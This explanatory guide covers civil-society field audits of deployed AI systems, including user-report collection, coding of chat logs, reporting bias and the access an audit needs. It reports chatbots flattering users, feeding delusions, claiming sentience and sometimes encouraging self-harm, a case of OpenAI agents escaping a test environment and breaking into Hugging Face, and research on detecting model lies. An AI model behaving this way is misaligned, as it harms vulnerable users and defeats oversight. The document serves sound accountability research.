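# Civil-society field audits of AI systems in use, and how to give them a standing role in AI governance

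## What a civil-society field audit is

A civil-society field audit is a structured test of an AI system that people already use, or that an organisation already uses on them. The testers are campaign groups, non-profit research organisations, newsrooms, unions or university teams that neither work for the system's maker nor take its money. They choose one system, decide what it should do, test it with a fixed procedure as the public encounters it, and document what they find.

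The States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit, ran such a test ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It collected nearly 1,000 AI answers to questions about elections in six states during the autumn of 2025 and the following winter. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the testers put basic questions, such as how to register to vote, to ChatGPT's free tier and the AI interface that accompanies Google Search. For Google, they used some accounts in incognito mode and others with a history of browsing election-sceptical websites, so the answers reflected any adjustments Google makes for individual users.

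### The model and the system in use

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the line between them as a practical legal problem, because the Act is meant to place different duties on model providers and system providers.

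Suppose a city council's website has a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. An AI company trained the underlying language model, and a software firm built the chatbot and sells it to councils. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The software firm is therefore the chatbot's provider, and the council is its deployer. If the council had commissioned a chatbot and launched it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

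Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 benefit questions right in the AI company's laboratory, but a council chatbot that uses the model gives a tenant a wrong answer about rent arrears. The council may have told the chatbot to keep replies under sixty words, which cuts off the exception that applies to this tenant. The search tool may have picked up last year's rates from an old page. The software firm's safety filter may answer the word "eviction" with only a helpline number. The tenant may have written in a second language, on a phone, while the laboratory questions were in tidy English. The AI company may also have changed the model since the laboratory test.

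*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) sorts such additions by whether they add information, change how the model behaves, bring in the user's own history, suppress material or only change the format. Model companies, deployers and users each control a few of them and typically cannot see the rest. The additions also affect one another. In the paper's example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a third-party classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis. The employer ends up with a formal report on file, an outcome that a test of the language model alone would never produce.

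A model can perform differently in a consumer product than through the developer interface (API), which programmers use to send it requests from their own software. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, using identical questions sent through the API and the ordinary chat window within seconds of each other. Across nine standard tests, all seven systems scored lower on average in the chat window, by a mean of 3.4 percentage points. The gap varied widely. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chat window, where a higher score means less sycophancy. GPT 5.3 Instant did better in the chat window on a few tests. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies'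 hidden instructions to the API requests reduced the typical gap, counted regardless of direction, only from 6.5 points to 6.4.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of each model, so part of the 3.4-point gap may come from a difference between versions. To make the comparison fair, they also switched off memory and, where they could, web search and other tools. The gap therefore leaves out how those features change the answers, which is much of what a field auditor cares about.

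The Princeton-led study *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined long personal conversations, where the drift of the exchange matters more than a single wrong answer. An AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, and research assistants graded each reply. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or feeding the delusion, through the developer interface as in the chat window. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT-5, which behaved worse in the chat window. Auditors therefore cannot apply a standard correction to laboratory scores to estimate how a model behaves in use.

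Updates can also change an audit's results. In an August 2025 run of the same prompts, ChatGPT-5's developer interface produced roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By early October, under the same name, it produced more helpful than harmful behaviour. The study is small (56 conversations), and its two human graders agreed only moderately. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the numbers are a poor guide to today's products. They are still good evidence that a score needs to be reported with the test date and how the model was accessed.

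Companies use this difference in their defence. Fortune (2024) reported that when outside testers criticised chatbots' election answers in early 2024, a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot. Testing the product itself removes that defence, but an auditor who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether a filter, an instruction or a new model version produced it. Wang and colleagues also warn that tests run through a chat window break easily and are hard to reproduce.

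### What people confuse it with

Testing before release checks some of the same things as a field audit, but for a different audience. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, told Stanford HAI (*Radical Proposal*, 2021) that companies' internal audits typically come before deployment and rarely become public. They also tend to serve the system's intended users, such as a police department, more than the people those users apply it to. Two terms in the AI Act could be confused with field audits, though neither definition requires an outsider to be involved. "Testing in real-world conditions" means a temporary trial that does not yet count as putting the system on the market, and "post-market monitoring" means the provider's own review of experience with the system after release.

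A compliance audit checks a company against a rule or standard, and the company usually picks the auditor and pays for the audit. It often checks paperwork and procedure. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's governance processes and documents but not the behaviour of any system in use. Reviews of AI companies' own safety rules can be just as narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review even if its chatbot gave tenants wrong information every day.

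Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with employee-like access, see far more than a field auditor can, but on terms agreed with the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for this general kind of access in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that tests from outside are useful but can miss serious risks below the surface, including risks from systems that a company runs only internally. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information about the most capable systems and the companies that build them. A field audit cannot replace that access, but it is still needed because the proposal leaves out companies that only deploy systems built by others, such as the council with its benefits chatbot. Brundage and colleagues expect that assessments of particular deployments will have to complement their scheme. They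 also warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, which is equally true of field audits.

Journalism and advocacy are the hardest to separate from field audits, because the same organisations do all three. A news story about one tenant who lost a home after bad advice from a chatbot may be accurate and important, but it does not show how often the chatbot fails tenants or whether it fails some groups more than others. A newsroom that puts 500 prepared questions to the chatbot and scores the answers against the benefit rules has done a field audit, even if it calls the result something else. Sometimes an auditor plans a structured test but cannot carry it out. Amnesty International set out to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, could not get access, and published its method and human rights findings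 instead.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors in most industries classify audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own product, as when the software firm tests its own chatbot. In a second-party audit, the examiner is the other party to a contract, such as the council, or someone that party hires. In a third-party audit, the examiner is outside that contract. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes this convention and separately distinguishes internal from external oversight. Oversight is internal if the overseer has an employment or contractual tie to the organisation it examines, and external otherwise.

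The two distinctions do not always match, because a third-party audit can be internal. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Raji and colleagues list that assessment as a third-party audit by convention, but the contract makes it internal oversight. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to hire "independent auditors", whom Birhane, Steed and colleagues also class as internal in *AI auditing* (2024). *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), by contrast, includes commercial audit firms and the bodies that certify products under EU law among external auditors. The labels are therefore a weak guide to independence, and it is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication. A civil-society field audit is both third-party and external.

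Whether a civil-society field audit counts as an audit is open to dispute. Raji and colleagues note that investigations by non-profits, journalists and academics are influential but "not conventionally considered audits per se". Conventionally, someone engages a third-party auditor, who typically works to standards set beforehand. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that audits algorithms, instead define an audit by its method, as a structured, independent assessment of a specific system, in use or close to it, that ends in documented findings. Their definition excludes thirteen of their own organisation's lighter assessments. By that standard, they count fewer than twenty published audits across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years. Birhane and colleagues require an audit to have a named target, stated expectations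 and the aim of holding someone to account.

The method-based definitions suit field audits better, since nobody commissions a campaign group to investigate a company. But the older convention guards against auditors choosing their criteria after seeing the results, which would let them fail almost any system. Civil-society auditors who want their findings taken as seriously as an audit should write down what counts as a failure before they begin.

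### Who does the work

Birhane and colleagues compared 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with the work of organisations outside universities, and found different strengths. Academics develop new methods and run demanding statistics, but they seldom call for change, with exceptions such as the early audits of face recognition. The word "accountability" appears in only 14% of the abstracts of their product audits. Newsrooms build their own tools to collect data at scale, and The Markup, an American outlet, often worked more thoroughly and reproducibly than some academic teams. Campaign groups use the widest range of methods and know how to take findings to the public and the courts, though some lack the skills for complex quantitative work. Legal non-profits such as Foxglove in Britain can go to court to force the disclosure of documents.

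Birhane and colleagues also judge that journalism had the greatest impact. The comparison is lopsided because it sets hundreds of ordinary academic papers against two of the best-known newsrooms and six prominent campaign groups. Their advice to collaborate across these fields does not depend on the ranking. Unions add evidence that the other groups often lack, because union members hold years of pay slips and messages from the systems that manage them.

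### The steps of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: discovering the harm, identifying the standard, analysing performance, and communicating the results. A working audit needs a finer division. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an audit of AI answers to election questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, organise their method under prompt development, data collection, "ground-truthing" (establishing the correct answers), response coding and limitations. With the work before and after the test included, and with money in hand from a source other than the company, the order is roughly this:

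1. Gather reports from users and turn them into a question about one named system.
2. Write down the expectation that the system has to meet, whether it comes from a law, an official source or the provider's own claims.
3. Secure access to the system, and to any records or documents that the question requires, and find out the legal risks.
4. Run the test, either by putting prepared questions and invented users to the system or by collecting records of what it did to real people. Note the date, the settings and the version, where the system shows one.
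5. Establish the correct answers, score the results and have someone else check the scoring.
6. Show the findings to the provider and the deployer, correct any errors, and publish the results together with the method and its limits.
7. Take the findings to whoever can act on them, and test again once the system has changed.

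## Turning user reports into a question that can be tested

Field audits start with the records people keep when a system treats them badly, such as screenshots, chat logs, complaints and pay slips. A single well-kept record can show that a harm happens and how it unfolds. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT heavily while writing a master's thesis. Over eight weeks he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market in a way that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs. He ended up in a psychiatric ward, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

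Doctors found no physical illness or drug use, which rules out two other explanations. He might still have become manic without the chatbot, since first episodes are common at that age, and one case cannot show how often this happens to other users. But an auditor can look for the same sequence in other conversations, where practical questions turn personal, the user's claims grow, and the chatbot agrees at each step.

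### Where reports come from

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, began collecting such cases after a relative spent three weeks in hospital, convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to describe theirs in an online form. He messaged about 25 people in the first week. Around ten replied, reporting six deaths or hospitalisations. This effort grew into a support group, the Human Line Project, which has about 200 members. Its moderators put researchers and journalists in touch with members willing to talk. By May 2026 the project had collected 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife*, which relays BBC reporting.

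Brisson went looking for people in trouble, so six in ten is not the rate at which chatbots put people in hospital. OpenAI, which has data on all its users, estimates that 0.07% of them show possible signs of mania or psychosis in a given week, or about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time. The estimate covers signs of illness from any cause, and NPR, which produced the Michigan Public story, could not verify it. The support group has detailed histories but no total number of users to compare them with, and OpenAI, which has that total, does not share most of its users' histories.

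Social media brings in far more complaints, but mostly about faults that make good posts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon filled Twitter with examples of its flattery, some of them dangerous. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the complaints worked partly because the fault affected nearly everyone and was easy to make funny, and because likes and retweets served as a crude count. Reddit threads about chatbot-fed "spiritual delusions" appeared at about the same time and brought no comparable response. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is speculative, and the flattery was also much easier to fix, because OpenAI could roll back the update. But a wrong housing-benefit rate is very unlikely to go viral, so someone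 auditing a council's benefits chatbot will learn more from advice centres, tenants' associations and the council's own complaints log.

Public incident collections are easier to search but less detailed. Members of the public can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather AI-related headlines from around the world. Dai and colleagues note that the entries in such collections are typically news events connected in some way with any AI system. For instance, one entry in the AI Incident Database concerns the New Orleans police's decision to use face-recognition software despite a ban, rather than a particular failure of the software. Because entries typically come from the news, the checking behind them is mostly done by newsrooms.

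An entry in the OECD's monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, gives a figure of around 3 million images in twelve days. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, along with the reasoning for classing the event as an incident, and warns readers not to report the information as its official view. An auditor who wants to use the 3 million figure should trace it to the original articles.

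Neither collection is likely to include the case of a tenant who lost a month's benefit after a bad answer, unless a newspaper wrote about it. Entries based on news reports also rarely record the full exchange or the system's version and settings. The collections are useful for finding out whether a similar system has failed elsewhere and who investigated it.

### Making a report usable

The auditor should first confirm that a report is genuine. A screenshot is easy to edit and usually cuts off the earlier messages. A conversation file exported from the service is better, and so is watching the person open the conversation in their own account. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed donated logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers reviewed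 every transcript by hand. Journalists had already corroborated some of the events in the logs, and separate interviews with many of the same people matched the logs. A group with hundreds of reports can instead verify a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are genuine.

For the council chatbot, a usable record would contain:

- the whole conversation as text, with the date, the time and the address of the page;
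- the version, if the chatbot shows one, and the settings, including the language, the device and whether the tenant had logged in;
- the facts that decide the right answer, such as income, rent and household size;
- what the tenant did next, and what it cost;
- a copy of the official benefit rules as they stood that day.

Gaps in the records limit what anyone can conclude. Moore and colleagues had to exclude logs that were hard to parse, such as image files. They could not tell which model nine of the 19 people had used, and only four people supplied demographic details, so they could not determine which groups suffer most. Chat logs are also intimate. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from its members' logs before the researchers saw them, and an auditor should do the same on a working copy and lock away the original. If a record reveals an ongoing danger, the provider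 may need a warning long before the audit is finished.

Duplicates are hard to spot because the same person can appear in several sources. Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had discovered world-changing mathematics, told his story to The New York Times, helped found the support group and sued OpenAI. Anyone adding up press stories, group members and lawsuits would count him three times. The BBC's 14 confirmed cases also include members of the Human Line Project, so they cannot simply be added to the project's 414. The auditor also needs to count events and faults separately. A tenant, her daughter and a local paper may all report the same wrong answer, which is a single event. If thirty tenants each receive the same outdated rate, the auditor should record thirty events and one fault.

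### Sorting reports by type of harm

Coding means attaching labels from a fixed list to each report, or to each message in it, so that the auditor can count and compare them. In the delusion study, Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. They recruited people between September 2025 and January 2026 through an online survey, public announcements, word of mouth and the Human Line Project. After reading logs, they drafted 53 codes and cut them to 28, each with a written definition and examples of messages that did and did not fit. For example, one code marks a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and another marks a user expressing suicidal thoughts.

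A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of seven or more as a match for most codes, and nine or more for those about harm. To check the model, they labelled 560 messages themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the human raters agreed with one another at 0.61, and the model agreed with the human majority at 0.57. For some codes, agreement was barely above chance, such as 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

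Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. Without that check, the study would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than half. The check did not cover unflagged messages, so the confirmed totals are probably too low.

In the logs, chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm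 in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, with 17% in one place and a third in others.

These percentages describe 19 people who came forward because something had gone badly wrong. The study has no ordinary users for comparison and few official diagnoses, and romantic messages may be a result of heavy use as easily as a cause of it. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI supported the work with a gift and free API use, so it falls outside the strict definition of a civil-society field audit. The study still provides a codebook and a set of concrete behaviours that a test of a current chatbot can look for.

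Sixty reports about a council chatbot are few enough for two people to code independently, without a language model, and then discuss where they differ. They should record the fault (a wrong amount, a missing exception, a refusal to answer) separately from its consequence, because the same missing exception may have no effect on one tenant but cause another to lose their home.

### Why report counts mislead

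Complaints predict real faults in other fields. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of American nursing homes in which complaints predicted how the homes did at later inspections, and another study that found reports to the US vaccine database, VAERS, pointed to real safety problems. VAERS also helped narrow down a problem. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and in later analysis of the reports, the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

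VAERS is useful partly because its staff look for patterns across reports and compare how often they occur with the rate normally expected. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, built its complaints system to pass each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from these findings. They also knew of no public system in mainstream use that pools individual reports about a particular AI system as VAERS does for a vaccine.

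People do not all complain at the same rate. Raji and colleagues report that residents of low-income and minority areas are less likely to use American cities' 311 lines to complain about street conditions and nuisances. The evidence on financial complaints is mixed. Recent work found a similar bias, but early complaints to the Bureau came, if anything, more from minority neighbourhoods. An auditor therefore cannot assume that poorer people always under-report, and has to check who under-reports problems with the system being audited.

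Suppose the council's chatbot serves two districts and does equal harm in both. (The figures are invented.)

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who used the chatbot | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmed by a wrong answer | 500 | 500 |
| Share of those harmed who report it | 10% | 2% |
| Reports received | 50 | 10 |
| Share of all reports | 83% | 17% |

An auditor who sees only the reports would conclude that the chatbot is five times as harmful in North, and might never visit South. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, give a way to work out what such counts can support. Their relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for everyone:

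relative risk = (group's share of reports ÷ group's share of users) ÷ (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

North has 83% of the reports and 50% of the users, so the first bracket is 1.67. It produces 0.10 reports per harm, against an average of 0.06 (60 reports for 1,000 harms), so the second bracket is also 1.67. Dividing the first by the second gives a relative risk of 1, which is correct. If the auditor does not know the reporting rates and assumes, as the paper does in an illustration, that no district's rate is more than 25% above average, the relative risk comes out as at least 1.67 ÷ 1.25, or 1.33. The auditor would then wrongly announce that people in North suffer at least a third more harm than average.

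When the researchers tried the method on real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the original data. But it also requires each group's share of the people who use the system and a defensible limit on how far reporting rates differ, and both must come from outside the reports. To account for mistaken reports, the paper has a second formula, which requires an estimate of how often harmed and unharmed people in each group file reports.

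A survey can be used to estimate the missing reporting rates. If the auditor questions 400 randomly chosen chatbot users in each district and finds that about 20 in each were harmed, the estimated rate of harm is 5%, give or take two percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a fivefold difference between the districts. With 10,000 users in each district, about 500 people were harmed in each. Dividing each district's reports by 500 gives reporting rates of 10% in North and 2% in South, so each report from North represents about ten harmed people and each report from South about fifty. These ratios hold only until the reporting rates change, which could happen within a week because of a local news story or a new complaints form.

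Many of the tenants surveyed will not know that an answer was wrong, so the interviewer should ask what they typed and what the system replied, then have a benefits adviser judge the answer. People who never complain may also ignore surveys, which would reintroduce the same bias. Visiting tenants in person and interviewing them in their own languages reduces this problem.

Targeted outreach is cheaper. Advice workers in South's libraries could ask every visitor about the chatbot. Outreach is valuable because it turns up kinds of failure that nobody in South had reported, such as wrong answers to questions in a language that few people in North speak. Reports might rise from 10 to 40, but the increase would not mean the chatbot had got worse, and comparing South's 40 reports with North's 50 would still not measure the difference in harm.

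### Choosing a target and writing the question

Repeated complaints are a good reason to audit a system, though a system that draws none may also need an audit. Severity should count for more than the number of complaints, so five from tenants who missed an appeal deadline should outweigh fifty from tenants who found the chatbot rude. The auditor also has to ask whether the suspected fault lies in the system, whether an outsider can test for it, and whether it would break any rule or promise. To test a complaint about low pay from an app, the auditor needs drivers' pay records from many trips, while testing a complaint about a wrong answer takes only a list of questions and access to the chatbot.

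Raji and colleagues recommend starting from existing law. They suggest asking whether an advertising platform breaks the disparate-treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, rather than asking "Is there bias?" For the narrower question, the law defines what counts as failure, and an authority can act on the answer.

"Is the council's chatbot safe?" is too broad to test. A testable version might be "When tenants in rent arrears ask the chatbot on the council's website whether they can get help with housing costs, does it state their entitlement correctly under the current benefit rules, and is it correct as often in Polish as in English?" This version specifies the system, the people, the task, the standard and the comparison. The auditor then has to write down what counts as a wrong answer, such as one that leaves out an exception that would change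 the tenant's entitlement, and how many wrong answers amount to a failure. A limit taken from the council's contract with the software firm will be harder to dispute than one the auditor invents.

Where no law applies, an auditor can test a company against its own promise. Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025 OpenAI described changes meant to make ChatGPT refer users at risk to real-world help such as crisis lines. Their logs suggest that this might fail late in long, affectionate conversations. The auditor could then ask, "If a user says they want to die after fifty affectionate messages, does ChatGPT's next reply point to a crisis line, as it does when the same words open a conversation?" The auditor can't answer this from the donated logs, because the question came from those logs and because they come from people already in trouble. The auditor needs new conversations with the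 current product.

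## How much access an audit needs, and how to get it

The auditor can hold those new conversations just by opening ChatGPT. Learning how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users in general would require OpenAI's records, and learning why would probably require access to the model's internals. Auditors should settle the question first and then use the least access that can answer it, because each further level of access gives the company more say over what they see and publish.

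With black-box access, an auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. White-box access also shows the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers learned in training). Neither term covers records of how people have used the system, which are more useful than the weights in many field audits.

### Eight routes into a system

The routes below run roughly in order of how much the auditor depends on the company.

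| Route | What it shows | What it hides | How the auditor can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface, such as a chat window | The product as an ordinary visitor meets it | The cause of an answer, and what other users see | The company blocks automated visits or demands a login |
| Developer interface | Many answers quickly, with settings the auditor controls | The instructions, filters and memory of the finished product | The company raises the price, changes the terms or retires the model |
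| Test accounts | How answers change with a user's stated age, place or history | How the system treats people with years of real history | The company closes accounts that break its identity rules |
| Collection of public posts | What a system has put before the public, at scale | Private messages and deleted posts | The company ends free access or blocks the auditor's software |
| Users' own data | What the system did to real people | Everyone who did not volunteer | The company drops its export function, or users withdraw consent |
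| Legal request for data | Internal records | Anything the auditor did not know to ask for | The company or a regulator refuses, delays or appeals |
| Court order | Documents that the company would not release willingly | Matters outside the lawsuit | The parties settle, or the judge keeps the documents secret |
| Cooperation | Potentially everything, including staff explanations | Whatever the agreement leaves out | The company ends the agreement or cuts the report |

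An auditor can compare the benefits chatbot's answers in English and Polish using only the council's public web page. The AI company's developer interface would be a poor substitute, because it bypasses whatever the software firm and the council added. But it can help locate a fault. If the bare model answers the rent arrears question correctly and the chatbot doesn't, the auditor has reason to suspect one of those additions.

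A test account has little conversation history, so a chatbot that uses months of past conversations may respond differently to a real user. Services that require a phone number or an identity document also limit how many accounts one auditor can open.

Collecting public posts used to be easy. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how platforms have since made it harder: X put a high price on its data feed, Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, and TikTok's research interface is buggy and has unexplained gaps. The alternative is scraping, or copying web pages automatically, but X has sued researchers for doing this.

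Companies find it harder to cut off access to users' own data in the EU, because data protection law there entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. Drivers for ride-hailing apps have used this right too. The auditor still sees data only from people who take part, like the 19 whose chat logs Moore and colleagues analysed.

Legal requests and court orders depend on someone having a right to enforce. Freedom-of-information law may cover the council's contract for its chatbot, for example, but it does not cover a private company's model. To get a court order, someone must have a legal claim and the money to sue. Even then, the judge may let the claimant's lawyers read documents but bar anyone from publishing them.

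An auditor can learn the most by cooperating with the company, but the company sets the terms. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor who accepts such terms should publish them alongside the findings.

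### What more access buys

Most arguments about access concern how much of a model's inner workings an auditor may see. Goyal and colleagues varied that, the number of queries the auditor can make, and the computing power available to analyse the answers. For each combination, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and scored it on cases where they already knew the truth.

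The researchers started with access to only the model's output, then added a measure of its confidence, then its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. They added these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured computing power by the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe.

| | Group differences | Manipulated answers | Lies |
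|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 1 to 1,400 per classifier | 100 to 3,000 per model |
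| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

More queries and more computing power improved estimates of group differences more than fuller access to the model did. For probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap between the groups. A larger probe, which takes more computing power, cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Fuller access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's predictions alone were enough for an accurate estimate.

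An auditor can measure a difference between groups from a system's outputs alone, because the difference is one group's average minus the other's. The main difficulty is collecting enough outputs. Suppose an auditor asks a council's chatbot 50 randomly chosen questions in English and 50 in Polish, and it gets 10% of the English ones and 20% of the Polish ones wrong. The margin of error on that ten-point difference is about 14 points either way, so there may be no real difference. With 500 questions in each language and the same error rates, the margin falls to about 4.4 points. Access to the model's hidden layers would do little to narrow the margin.

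The result on computing power carries over less well. An auditor can estimate the gap by subtracting two averages on a pocket calculator, but the probe needed more parameters because it had to learn from examples how to estimate it.

The manipulation task simulates a developer who cheats by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The researchers chose the substitute so that the prediction flipped while the model's confidence stayed about the same. A probe that saw only the predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the confidence score raised the average by 0.08, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but a larger probe rarely helped.

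If a developer swaps the auditor's input for a different one, the auditor can't detect the swap from outputs alone, such as a bare "yes", without already knowing how the model behaves. The numbers in the model's hidden layers carry traces of the input, and a developer would find it harder to fake consistent numbers across many layers than to change one answer.

An auditor without white-box access can still look for this kind of cheating by comparing the audit's results with evidence from another source. Suppose the software firm recognised the auditor's questions and sent them to a more careful model. Further questions from the same address would not expose this, but transcripts that tenants had saved might. Researchers already make such comparisons with social media data. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk by LK Seiling and Sophia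 Graf, who track how platforms treat researchers, on how checks against scraped data have repeatedly shown that the data platforms supply are incomplete and unreliable.

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts from four large language models. In the main test, each model had either received an instruction to deceive or been asked for the truth, and a lie was a wrong answer to something the model otherwise got right. One hidden layer raised the average score by 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts partly made up for the missing internals:

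| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. The score from the reply text alone was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule that set the same level of access for every model would give some auditors too little and others more than they needed.

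The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under pressure changed the answer it gave in neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. Extra training data slightly lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies, possibly because the probes had learned the details of one kind too closely. This is a serious weakness for field auditors, who seldom know in advance how a system might deceive them.

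These audits were simulated and differ from fieldwork in important ways. The small classifiers took only five inputs and learned from invented data. To measure group differences, the researchers trained their probes on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they knew, whereas a field auditor faces one system with an unknown gap. Their main charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, and a real auditor would not know which run was best. But a better method might get more from the same resources. The study did not vary access to logs, internal documents or user records, which a field auditor is more likely to need than hidden layers.

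### Whether black-box access is enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues endorse this position in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024). Casper and colleagues reasoned that white-box access lets an auditor search for failures more effectively, study how the model reaches an answer, and retrain it to see what it can do. They also wanted auditors to see documents, code and data from the model's development.

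Experimental evidence supports this. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to the developer interface did not. Their own manipulation results are consistent with that finding.

The group-difference results limit the argument but don't refute it. Access to internals is most valuable when auditors are looking for something the system does not normally reveal, such as a hidden objective or a substituted answer. Field auditors more often want to know how frequently a product gives wrong or unequal answers, which they can measure from its outputs. If the council's chatbot is quoting last year's rates from an old page, auditors will learn more about the cause from the search tool's logs than from the model's weights.

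Civil-society auditors in the EU have little legal right to data or models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no access to either. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data, but only from the largest platforms and search engines.

### Article 40, step by step

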